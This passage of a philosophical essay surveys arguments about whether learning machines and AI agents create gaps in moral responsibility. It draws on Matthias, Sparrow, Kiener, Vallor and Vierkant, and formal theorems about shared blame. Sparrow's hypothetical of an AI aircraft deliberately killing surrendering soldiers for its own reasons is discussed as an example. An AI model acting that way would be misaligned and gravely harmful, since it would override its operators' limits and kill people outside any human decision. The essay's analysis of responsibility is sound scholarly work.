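3. A learning machine will make some errors, and its makers cannot predict which ones. (This rests on unpredictability.)
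4. The makers therefore lack the knowledge and control that they would need to be responsible for a particular error. (This rests on both.)
5. The operators are no better placed. No manual can tell them what the machine will do, and it often works too fast, or with too much information, for them to supervise it. (This also rests on both.)
6. The machine cannot be responsible either. (This rests on its not being a moral agent.)
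7. So nobody is responsible for the error.

The argument depends mainly on unpredictability, though opacity helps it by removing one way of finding errors early. Drivers can control a car without understanding its engine because the car responds predictably to the pedals, and an opaque machine with a reliable manual would create no responsibility gap. Conversely, the elevator's maker could understand every setting in the controller and still not know how it will behave after learning from next week's passengers.

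Matthias says little about the machine's own responsibility. He attributes the errors to the machine rather than to its designer or operator, but he treats the gap as a problem about human responsibility. For most of the paper, he also doesn't distinguish moral from legal responsibility. The two may differ, since *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took.

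### A thousand foreseeable errors

The argument depends heavily on the step from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is responsible for it". Suppose the bank's tests show that its model gets 1 per cent of decisions wrong, and the bank expects to make 100,000 decisions this year. It can expect 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the total has roughly a 95 per cent chance of being between 940 and 1,060. The chance of no errors at all is 0.99^100,000, a decimal with more than 400 zeros after the point.

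Errors by a single model are not independent, because a recession, for instance, could make the model misjudge many applicants at once. The true range is therefore wider, but the bank can still be practically certain that it will wrong somebody. Yet for any one application, the bank should be 99 per cent confident that the model will get it right, so it can foresee the thousand errors but not which applications they will affect.

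Matthias considers this kind of knowledge in a footnote, using the example of a manufacturer that knows 97 per cent of its elevators operate within 1 per cent of their best performance. He says that this fact "is not a guarantee against errors of the machine", and so does not help to settle who is responsible. The manufacturer cannot use an error rate to predict which elevator will fail, or when, and so cannot use it to prevent that particular failure.

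That is true, but people are often responsible for harm they had no guarantee of avoiding. Someone who drives past a school at twice the speed limit every morning cannot know on which morning a child will step into the road. If one does, not having known the day would be a poor excuse. In the treadmill example, some philosophers held that John must have had in mind the kind of harm that occurred to be responsible for it. A bank that has measured its error rate meets even that stricter condition, because it expects to wrongly refuse some sound applicants. It also has some control over how many it refuses, since it could pay officers to review the borderline cases.

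Matthias partly concedes this in other footnotes. He allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a risky elevator without a proper warning in the manual, though he calls this a different point. He also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If everyone knows about the false alarms beforehand, Matthias says, society has chosen to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to be greater. So he accepts that somebody can be responsible for selling or adopting a machine. The gap he has in mind is the remaining responsibility for one particular wait or false alarm. In the lending case, once the bank has answered for accepting a thousand wrongful refusals, it is hard to say what responsibility for a particular refusal would add.

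His argument is stronger when nobody could have foreseen even what kind of error would occur. In another of his examples, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child and injures it. The maker had no error rate for galloping, because nobody had thought the dog might gallop.

AI agents resemble the robot dog more than the elevator. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. It might send an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. It might also decline one meeting after another, each for a sensible reason, until a student has lost all contact with their supervisor. The research leader could check every message, but there would be little point in having the agent if they did. An error rate would also be hard to measure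 for mistakes like the second one, which exist only as a pattern across many reasonable decisions.

Critics reject the argument even for AI agents. Baum and colleagues say that a theory requiring control of each act would produce a responsibility gap "by construction". In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener finds an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) traces a machine's behaviour back to human intentions unless the machine can replace its own goals.

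### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives the best-known version of the argument, using a case that psychologists later adapted for an experiment on blame. An aircraft controlled by AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI does this deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or because the killing would frighten other soldiers. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken its target. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

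Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are responsible. If they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns and makes its own choices may do things that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

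The commanding officer seems a better candidate, but Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer if a weapon really chooses its target. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts that the officer would be responsible in the same way for the victims of autonomous weapons if those weapons were merely unpredictable. Unlike a shell, though, a weapon that really chooses its target acts in ways that the officer's orders influence but do not determine.

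The remaining candidate is the machine. Sparrow argues that something can be morally responsible only if people could in principle punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. The machine would have to suffer in a way that could move people to sympathy, so draining its battery would not be enough. People would also owe it compensation if they punished it and it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

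Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not control them, but who are too young to be fully responsible for what they do. He also holds that someone must be able to answer for each death in war, partly out of respect for the enemy and partly because relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He regards some failures to meet this principle as regrettable but inevitable, because there are accidents for which nobody can fairly be blamed. But he concludes that it is unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find some way to live with the gap.

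Sparrow's remark about artillery counts against Matthias. The bank's model is much like a gun that drops one shell in a hundred off target, and the elevator is not very different. If unpredictability does not excuse the officer, it is unclear why it should excuse the bank. Sparrow's own argument therefore depends on machines that are more than unpredictable. He has in mind future machines with something like beliefs, desires and values of their own. He admits that the sense in which they "could" attack the wrong target remains "somewhat mysterious", and he says that the weapons of 2007 raised no new problem of responsibility.

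Today's agents are somewhere in between. Unlike a homing torpedo, they find methods that nobody gave them, but this kind of autonomy does not show that their actions are their own in the way Sparrow requires. Even if it did, other people could share responsibility for those actions, as Sparrow concedes in a note, for example by creating the circumstances in which the agent acts. His comparison with children supports this, since adults who send children into battle are surely to blame for doing so, whether or not they control each shot.

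### Four gaps with different causes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists because both treat the responsibility gap as new and intractable. They also think Matthias and Sparrow focus too much on blame, and they describe four gaps that AI can widen.

The gap Matthias described is a culpability gap, in which harm occurs and everyone has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute it to unpredictable, opaque systems and the large number of people involved. An automated car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, separate suppliers of software and machine learning, thousands of other drivers whose data it uses, and agencies that license and regulate it. In the lending case, the officer, the managers, the vendor and whoever supplied the credit records could each say they did not foresee a particular refusal. If such excuses work regularly, people have less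 reason to be careful.

In a moral accountability gap, people become less able to explain their actions to one another. A doctor who relies on a deep-learning system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis, and the system's designers may be unable to as well. A loan officer has the same difficulty explaining a refusal to an applicant. Opacity is only one cause. Companies also keep their systems secret, so the officer might be unable to explain even a simple scorecard if the vendor would not disclose it. Long chains of decisions also make it hard to see whose reasons mattered.

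Public accountability is a duty of politicians and public agencies. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from the officials who deal with citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and seldom have to answer questions in public. A government agency that used a private bank's lending model to award student loans would therefore have a gap in public accountability, while the bank, strictly speaking, would not, because it never had that duty.

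The remaining gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. People may not recognise this duty, or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that harm to users' well-being or privacy is not the manager's concern. The bank's managers would be in a similar position if they checked how well the model predicted defaults but never asked what happened to the people it rejected.

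The culpability gap is the only one in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. The gaps in accountability and active responsibility would exist even if Matthias were wrong. A failure of active responsibility can close a culpability gap, because managers who should have tested the model but didn't cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to settle the matter mathematically. They set out to prove that when AI agents in a group with people are autonomous enough, no assignment of responsibility to individuals can be satisfactory. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which can go to people or machines, and they impose four requirements:

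- Anyone with a share had some causal effect on the outcome.
- Nobody's share is greater than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- At least one share reaches a minimum size.
- The shares add up to 1.

They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying the proportion of its actions that its human supervisor would not approve by the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If the supervisor would not approve 80 per cent of an agent's actions, and the agent's beliefs are 50 per cent independent, its autonomy is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

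The proof makes three assumptions. The first is that each agent's behaviour partly follows human wishes and partly doesn't. The second is that people and machines can foresee an outcome to some extent if, and only if, they affect it. The third is that feedback within the group settles to a single stable result. However autonomous the agents are, the theorem applies only if the group also contains a loop in which people and AI agents influence each other, as when a doctor acts on a model's advice and the results go back into the model.

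Let Λ be the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in any such loop, and let *n* be the number of people and machines in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. Nobody's share can then exceed 1 − Λ, so the shares together cannot exceed *n*(1 − Λ). This limit is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, and the shares then cannot add up to 1.

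Suppose a loan officer works in a loop with two AI agents. With three members, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member's share of the responsibility is at most 0.3. The shares then total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

None of the paper's three main examples reaches its threshold of 0.67 for Λ. Tibebu and Shemtaga open with a case in which hospital software reallocates ventilators and a patient dies, and they say that existing frameworks cannot settle who is accountable. But in their simplified model of such a hospital, Λ is 0.175. A group of trading agents scores 0.621, and a system for drafting government policy has no loop. They get past the threshold by supposing that the trading agents become more autonomous. They also ran the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this tests whether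 the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

The contradiction comes from limiting each person's share of responsibility to what they could foresee while also requiring the shares to add up to 1. These requirements can conflict even without AI. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The shooter foresaw the death with a probability of one in six, so the shooter's share cannot exceed one sixth. Nobody else did anything, so nobody would be responsible for the other five sixths. It is far more plausible that the shooter is fully responsible and the limit on shares is wrong.

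The result also depends on how one describes the outcome. The probability that the model will wrongly refuse a particular applicant is only 0.01, but the probability that it will wrongly refuse someone this year is almost 1. The bank can foresee the second outcome however little anyone can predict about individual decisions, so high autonomy does not always make an outcome hard to foresee, although the proof requires that it does. The theorem therefore does not settle the dispute about Matthias's footnote.

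Below the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga's method divides responsibility in proportion to foresight and gives shares to machines. If the loan officer and the two AI agents could foresee an outcome equally well, the agents would receive two thirds of the responsibility. Matthias and Sparrow would not count that as a solution. Tibebu and Shemtaga also show that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole, as many people already believe companies can be.

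### Gaps in committees

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove a different theorem, without dividing responsibility into shares. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have made sure it did not happen, so several people can be responsible for the same outcome. To launch certain American nuclear missiles, the president must give the order and two officers must turn their keys together. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because any one could have prevented it. If the country comes under attack and the president does not retaliate, nobody is responsible for the failure, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch.

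Gaps of this kind can arise without machines. When a three-member committee decides by secret majority vote, no member can guarantee either result alone, so none is individually responsible. Naumov and Tao prove that a decision procedure has no gaps only if every possible course of events includes a point at which one person could have settled the matter either way. A dean who may decide a question personally or pass it to a committee is such a person, and remains responsible for whatever the committee decides. By this standard, a bank has no gap as long as one manager can approve or refuse any application.

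That result assumes that everyone knows what has happened so far. Naumov and Tao also consider Bob, who draws one of two straws without being able to see which is shorter. Bob could have drawn the other straw, but it seems wrong to blame him, because he did not know which choice would prevent the bad result. They therefore count a person as responsible only if that person had the power to prevent the outcome and knew how to do so. A loan officer who may override any refusal, but cannot tell which refusals are wrong, is in much the same position as Bob. For this officer, opacity matters in its own right, and a reliable explanation of the model's decisions could turn the formal power to override them into real control.

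## Arguments that people remain responsible

A loan officer who cannot tell which of the model's refusals are wrong still knows that some are, as do the managers who bought the model and the vendor who sold it. Many philosophers think this knowledge is enough to make somebody responsible for an unjust refusal. Others reject the responsibility gap because they disagree with Matthias about what responsibility requires or what a gap is. Because these philosophers dispute different premises, a defender of the gap has to answer each objection separately.

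### Choosing an unpredictable machine

Matthias argued that the makers and users of a learning machine lack the knowledge and control they would need to be responsible for its errors. The most obvious reply is that they knew the machine was unpredictable and used it anyway. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, attribute this reply to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich and to Deborah Johnson. Even if nobody could have prevented the particular accident, somebody could have decided not to give the task to an unpredictable machine.

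People already reason this way about other risks. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control over the car at that moment and did not know the seizure was coming, but knew one could happen and chose to drive. That is enough to make them responsible, even if a court would not punish them severely.

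Köhler (2020) gives the fullest version of this objection in *Instrumental Robots*, comparing AI with trained animals. A police dog makes some decisions of its own, and no handler can be certain what it will do. Yet nobody thinks that dog bites create a responsibility gap. The trainer must prepare the dog well enough for the job, warn buyers about its dangers and check that handlers can manage it. The handler must protect bystanders and keep the dog out of situations where the risk is too high. A trainer or handler who neglects these duties is responsible if the dog bites someone. Köhler argues that the designers and users of AI have similar but stricter duties, because they have much more control over a machine than anyone has over a dog.

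He also distinguishes two kinds of unpredictability. In the first, nobody can predict what the system will do. This is harmless in a strong chess program, because a surprising move hurts no one. Sending an armed robot that unpredictable into battle is reckless, and whoever does so is responsible for the results. Most commercial systems are unpredictable in a milder way. They usually work, but nobody can rule out an occasional failure. Responsibility then depends on how likely and how serious the harm was, and on how careful people were. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, Köhler calls the harm an accident. In his view, this leaves no responsibility gap, because nobody ought to be responsible for such an accident.

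The philosopher Peter Königs goes further. According to Da Silva, Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage" because the harm that people attribute to autonomous systems comes from reckless or malicious developers and users. That is too strong. A bank could test its model thoroughly, tell applicants about its error rate, pay officers to review borderline cases, and still refuse someone who would have repaid, without anyone being reckless or malicious. Köhler's view fits this case better because it allows for accidents.

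### When refusing would also cost lives

People who believe there is a responsibility gap reply that users often have no good alternative to an unpredictable machine. Matthias thought that society could not do without learning systems. Vallor and Vierkant report a similar argument from the philosopher Daniel Tigard, that as these systems become more useful and safer overall, refusing to use them means giving up large benefits to avoid a smaller harm. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that a commander who refuses to use AI where it could reasonably reduce civilian deaths may also have "dirty hands", a philosophers' term for the guilt that remains when someone does harm for good reasons.

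Suppose a region has no senior pathologist, and 100 people there die each year because nobody finds their lung cancer in time. Matthias's program for detecting the cancer would save 60 of them, but its false alarms would lead to needless operations that kill five healthy people. A health minister who adopts the program can therefore expect 45 deaths a year instead of 100. The minister could have refused, but that would have been worse, so having had a choice does not make the minister culpable for the five deaths.

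The minister still has some responsibility for these deaths. The minister adopted the program knowing that it would probably kill some healthy people, and owes their families the reasons for that decision. The minister is also to blame if a cheap second test before each operation would have prevented most of the deaths and the minister did not pay for it. But if nobody could have prevented them, they resemble the rare deaths caused by a vaccine that saves far more people than it kills. The families should receive an explanation and compensation. Anyone who claims that there is also a gap in blame, because someone ought to be to blame and nobody is, has to explain why someone ought to be, and a machine's involvement does not explain it.

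The case for a responsibility gap is stronger when nobody foresaw even the kind of harm that occurred. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that a gap may remain in such cases. One example is Matthias's robot dog, which learned to gallop and ran into a child. Its maker might have known that a learning machine would eventually do something surprising, but that knowledge is too vague to suggest a test for galloping.

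Vague knowledge can still be a reason for general precautions, though. The maker could have limited the dog's speed and weight, padded its body, and tested it around crash-test dummies before selling it to families. A company that deploys an AI agent can also restrict the agent's access and start with tasks whose results are easy to reverse. A maker who skips such precautions is to blame for the resulting injury, even if nobody imagined it in particular. If the maker takes all of them and the dog still hurts someone, the injury is an accident in Köhler's sense. This objection therefore deals with most of the cases that worried Matthias, although it often shows that someone is accountable rather than culpable.

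### Too many people responsible

Kiener thinks that even people who had an accident in this sense are responsible for it. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. According to Kiener, the child's parents have a right to ask the driver what happened and what precautions he took, and he has a duty to tell them, even if he can say little more than that he did his best and could not have avoided the accident.

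Kiener calls this duty "strict moral answerability". It is strict because it does not require fault, and it is a form of what this debate usually calls accountability. A person has the duty if they caused or contributed to a harm of a kind they had an obligation to guard against. Drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, so the lorry driver has the duty even though he was careful.

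Kiener's argument for this duty builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something remains when a person fails to do it. A parent who had a reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, now has a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone. He can no longer do that, and Kiener thinks answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do. Kiener regards this argument as the best explanation of why shrugging would be wrong, not as a conclusive proof.

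On this view, AI produces an abundance of responsibility. Kiener imagines an automated car with software written by Carol. The software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it. The same may be true of testers, regulators, safety consultants and the designers of the car's warning signals.

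A person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too. Kiener borrows Michael Zimmerman's distinction between being fully responsible and being solely responsible. If two assassins shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal, each is fully responsible for the death, and neither can use the other's shot as an excuse. On this view, it is a mistake to divide responsibility into shares that must add up to 1, as Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem does. But a person must still have contributed to the outcome. If Carol had written a faulty backup system that would have caused the crash but was never used, she would not be responsible for the crash.

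When so many people are responsible, it is hard to hold them all to account. Nobody has the time to question everyone who contributed to a crash, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that suitable people voluntarily take responsibility. Because they were already answerable, volunteering gives others permission to single them out rather than creating a new responsibility.

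Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap can object that this changes the subject, because Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both missing and needed. No human is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but nobody calls that a gap. He thinks that if everyone involved in an accident answered to the people harmed, there would be no further need for blame unless their answers revealed that someone was at fault.

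This largely meets Sparrow's demand that relatives of the dead should be able to learn who was responsible and why. It is less convincing in the lending case. Suppose a wrongly refused applicant received 40 letters, each from someone who had done their best and failed for reasons beyond their control. The applicant still wouldn't know whether somebody should have tested the model better. To find that out, someone would have to compare the letters with the bank's records and look for negligence. Answers matter partly because they help to show who was at fault, so Kiener's scheme needs an investigator as well as people willing to answer.

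### An old problem with many hands

Carol and Dan's crash suggests that the problem may not be about AI at all. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap always reduces to one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agency one attributes to AI. These are the problem of many hands and the question of whether a collective, such as a company, can itself be responsible.

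Groups can produce puzzles about responsibility without machines. Da Silva discusses an example by the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a three-member committee at an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund a safety measure. The cut goes ahead only if a majority votes yes on each of three questions. Suppose Ann and Bea vote yes on the first question, Ann and Cal on the second, and Bea and Cal on the third. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the firm cuts everyone's pay. Yet each member voted no on one question and therefore opposed the cut, so an employee who feels wronged cannot find anyone who wanted it.

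Defenders of the gap can answer that the problem of many hands is usually a problem of finding out who is responsible, while in a true gap nobody is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the difference with a piece of chewing gum on a pavement. Whoever dropped it is to blame, but the person who steps in it will never learn who that was. The ferry that sank in 1987 is a more complicated example of the same problem. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not made the bulkheads on the car deck watertight. Several people were at fault, and the difficulty was working out how much blame each deserved. Better records would have helped with that, but they would not reveal a culprit if everyone involved had behaved properly.

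Llorca Albareda's claim can be tested against a case in which only one person is responsible for an AI system. Vallor and Vierkant describe a doctor who invents a diagnostic program, builds it and is the only person to use it. The program makes a serious mistake that the doctor cannot explain. They think the patient would have no doubt about whom to turn to, which suggests that in ordinary cases the number of people involved makes it hard to say who must answer. But the example does not settle whether the doctor deserves blame. If the program failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the doctor may have an excuse even though no one else was involved. Llorca Albareda's reduction therefore works better for accountability than for culpability.

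Treating companies as responsible, the other half of the reduction, works well enough in the lending case if the bank did everything itself. It works less well when one company trains the model, another supplies the credit records and a third runs the computers. Vallor and Vierkant point out that the organisations behind an AI system are usually too diverse to share a collective identity. A court could still divide the costs between them, but it would be odd to treat them as a single wrongdoer.

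### Not knowing one's own mind

All these objections either leave the knowledge and control conditions largely intact or add a kind of responsibility that doesn't require them. Vallor and Vierkant argue that the two conditions distract from the question of what is special about AI, because people often fail to meet them even when no machine is involved. They cite experiments in which seeing a national flag moved participants to vote for more centrist parties, and in which reading words about helpfulness made some participants give more to others. Hunger and tiredness also affect people's decisions without their noticing. When asked why they acted as they did, people often make up a reason, much as language models do, and believe it. If such failures removed responsibility, people would rarely be responsible for what they do.

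Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute whether many of these results can be reproduced. But their argument does not depend on any single experiment, and the study of stocking shoppers who misidentified their own reasons would support it just as well.

A bank cannot escape responsibility merely by using the common excuse that it does not know why its model gave someone a low score. If a loan officer working without a model turned down a sound applicant because of a vague bad feeling, nobody would excuse the officer for honestly not knowing where the feeling came from.

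But people can know less about what a machine is doing than about what they are doing themselves. The knowledge condition requires people to know what they are doing and what might follow, but not what caused them to do it. The shoppers did not know why they preferred the pair of stockings on the right, but they knew which pair they had chosen. Similarly, an officer with an unconscious prejudice knows that they are refusing an applicant. But a research leader whose AI agent has sent an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person may not know that it sent anything.

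The officer's prejudice, even if unconscious, is also part of the officer's own way of judging people, and criticism may help them notice and correct it. An officer can therefore have what Fischer calls guidance control without much insight into how they deliberate. The model's calculations are not part of the officer's deliberation in the same sense, even if the officer signs the letter.

These differences favour the defenders of the gap, but another counts against them. A bank can choose whether to buy a model, and can test it on thousands of old applications before using it, whereas people cannot choose whether to have a mind that they only partly understand. So people know less about a machine than about themselves, but they can often reduce that ignorance more easily, and those who could have reduced it have a weaker excuse.

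### Nobody who has to face the people harmed

If people can be responsible despite such limited self-knowledge, something else must justify holding them responsible. Vallor and Vierkant adopt a view developed by the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, which builds on Strawson's work on resentment and gratitude. On this view, being a responsible person is more like being a good mountain biker, which takes constant practice, than like being lactose intolerant, which is a stable fact about someone. Other people's reactions are part of the practice, and resentment and blame are justified partly because they help people become more sensitive to the harm they may do.

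Blame can work only if the person who receives it can be moved by it. Vallor and Vierkant see a real problem with AI here, which they call the vulnerability gap. People trust the system and may be badly hurt by it, but nobody behind the system has a relationship with them or feels their reaction.

They compare two medical errors that each leave a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a clinician misses the correct diagnosis and cannot say why, even afterwards. The patient still knows who has to answer for it. The clinician's reputation, job and conscience are at stake, and seeing the patient's distress may lead the clinician to check with a colleague next time. In the second, the patient uploads some test results and receives a wrong diagnosis from an AI system. The medical professional closest to the case checks samples of the system's output and has never met the patient. Engineers,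 data scientists and researchers share the work of evaluating the system, and none of them has any special reason to think they must answer to this patient.

Putting a person in front of the public does not solve the problem by itself. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline employee at a desk with a stranded passenger. Ten years earlier, the employee could have phoned the operations centre and argued for a seat on another flight. Now the employee can only read from the screen and recommend an app. The passenger's anger reaches someone who can't use it to do better. It also wrongs the employee, who would like to help and can't. The loan officer who delivers the model's refusals is in much the same position.

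Vallor and Vierkant accept that companies and bureaucracies had vulnerability gaps long before AI. They think AI makes these gaps worse by separating acts that used to belong together, so that nobody connects the intention with the result. An artist who would be ashamed of copying a colleague's work may feel little shame when an image generator does the copying.

This account will not satisfy someone who believes that blame must be deserved. Blaming a clinician for an unavoidable mistake might make that clinician more careful, but it would still be unfair. Vallor and Vierkant partly meet this objection, since they require the person's own agency to be involved in the harm and allow that the person's answer may clear them of blame. Still, in the case of the uploaded test results, nobody has to answer to the patient, which is a gap in accountability rather than culpability. A hospital could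 narrow this gap by naming a doctor to meet patients whom the system has misdiagnosed, provided that the doctor also has the power to get the system corrected or withdrawn.

### Whether the idea of a gap makes sense

A more radical objection is that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a gap as a case in which a machine or organisation did something for which blame is fitting, although no human can rightly receive the blame. Their argument runs as follows:

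1. Suppose there is a responsibility gap. Then blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
3. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
4. So it is possible to blame someone after all, and the supposed gap does not exist.

The argument depends on the principle that people can have a reason to do something only if it is possible, but this is open to doubt. A borrower who has lost everything still seems to have a reason to repay a loan, even though repaying it is impossible.

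A defender of the gap can also avoid the contradiction by defining the gap differently. Da Silva describes it as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and how much anyone can bear under the leading theories. Feelings and theories can conflict without any logical contradiction. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge that other useful definitions exist, so their argument refutes one definition of the gap without resolving the worry behind it.

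The case that people remain responsible is more persuasive when it includes an explanation of why people think they see gaps in responsibility. Some harms are blameless, as when a sober and careful driver has an accident because the sun is in their eyes. In other cases the blame is indirect. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of the crash but is to blame for having got into the car. A machine operator in a factory may have an excuse for an injury because the safety officers never installed the right equipment, and then the safety officers are to blame. Likewise, if an automated car crashes because its engineers were careless, the engineers are indirectly to blame. Anyone who sets up a system so that a machine will shield them from blame is to blame for doing so.

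Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to comparing machines with adult humans. Sparrow pointed out that a pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers would face charges, and took this as a sign that something is missing when an AI does the same. They reply that today's machines have no capacity for moral judgement, so a fairer comparison is with young children, whom nobody blames either. That is a good reason not to blame the machine, but it does not excuse the adults involved, just as a child soldier's age does not excuse the officer who sent the child into battle.

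### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp 2023) asks whether a machine is safe enough to use, rather than whom to blame after an accident. A system has a control gap if its actual control over its behaviour falls short of the moral control it should have. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The paper argues that a machine without this ability should at least behave as if it had it. In practice, a system has a control gap when it exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable.

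On this definition, a drunk driver who gets home safely has a control gap, but the sober driver dazzled by the sun does not, however bad the accident. Organisations can have control gaps too, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention one that has grown too quickly for its managers to keep up. The duty to close such gaps falls largely on the people who make a system or decide where it may operate, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They can improve the system, give its operators better ways to intervene, surround it with safety barriers, or restrict where it works, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

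This approach lets people find a control gap before it hurts anyone. Without waiting for a complaint, the bank can discover that its model rejects too many sound applicants. But whether there is a gap depends on what counts as an acceptable risk. Two critics took the proposal to mean that a machine is acceptable if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny this and say that machines may have to meet a higher standard. The bank would still need to know how much higher before it could tell whether its model had a control gap. That answer also would not satisfy an applicant who wanted to know why an acceptably safe model had wrongly refused them.

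Veluwenkamp later replaced the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025). An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a "control misalignment" is a case in which control is not where it ought to be. The ferry disaster looks like an epistemic responsibility gap. A loan officer whom the bank expects to catch the model's mistakes, but who has no way to recognise them, looks like a case of control misalignment. An investigation may resolve the ferry case by revealing who was at fault, but the loan officer needs better information and the authority to act on it.

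### Denying that AI is special, and welcoming the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard argues that people have many ways of holding one another responsible, and that these are flexible enough to cope with new technology. If a dog bites someone, people don't blame it as they would a person, but they know what to demand of its owner. They can also demand that a system do better in future, without settling who deserved blame for the past. Tigard rejects both the pessimists who want to stop building autonomous systems and the optimists who want to bridge the supposed gap.

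Vallor and Vierkant agree with much of this but find it too optimistic. People keep demanding answers from one another even though the answers are often wrong, but this doesn't show that they are right to do so. Tigard has also suggested that AI systems could supply some explanations. A machine could tell a patient which test result led to a wrong diagnosis, but it would feel no remorse, and the people who built it might never hear of the patient.

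The philosopher John Danaher accepts that AI creates responsibility gaps but argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some of them are welcome. These gaps involve tragic choices, in which even the right decision seriously harms someone, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two dying patients. According to Da Silva, Danaher sees three ways to respond: people can pretend that the choice is not tragic, make it and live with the consequences, or delegate it. He thinks delegating it to a machine is sometimes best, because the machine feels no anguish and the doctor is spared years of guilt over a correct decision. The victim's family may still want someone punished, which is a separate problem that Danaher calls a retribution gap.

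The doctor does benefit, but the responsibility gap may be smaller than Danaher suggests. Someone has to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient, the sicker one or the one who arrived first, and someone has to put it in charge. The hospital can answer for those decisions without making any doctor choose at the bedside. Institutions also risk treating ordinary decisions as tragic ones. A bank might want to spare its staff the discomfort of refusing people, but a wrongly refused loan is usually a mistake that somebody could have corrected.

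*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* offers another reason not to fear a responsibility gap. Blame helps prevent the same wrong from happening again and shows respect for the victim, but both are possible without blame. An engineer can repair a faulty program even if nobody was at fault, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier even if there is nobody to punish. The point about repairs is only partly convincing, because companies are more likely to pay for them when they expect to be held responsible. A funeral also does not tell the soldier's family why he died.

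Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts philosophers into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who believe they exist but aren't very concerned, and those who believe they exist and are worried. Danaher belongs to the unworried group, and most of the other critics are doubters. But the doubters deny different premises, and several of them think AI makes an old problem worse.

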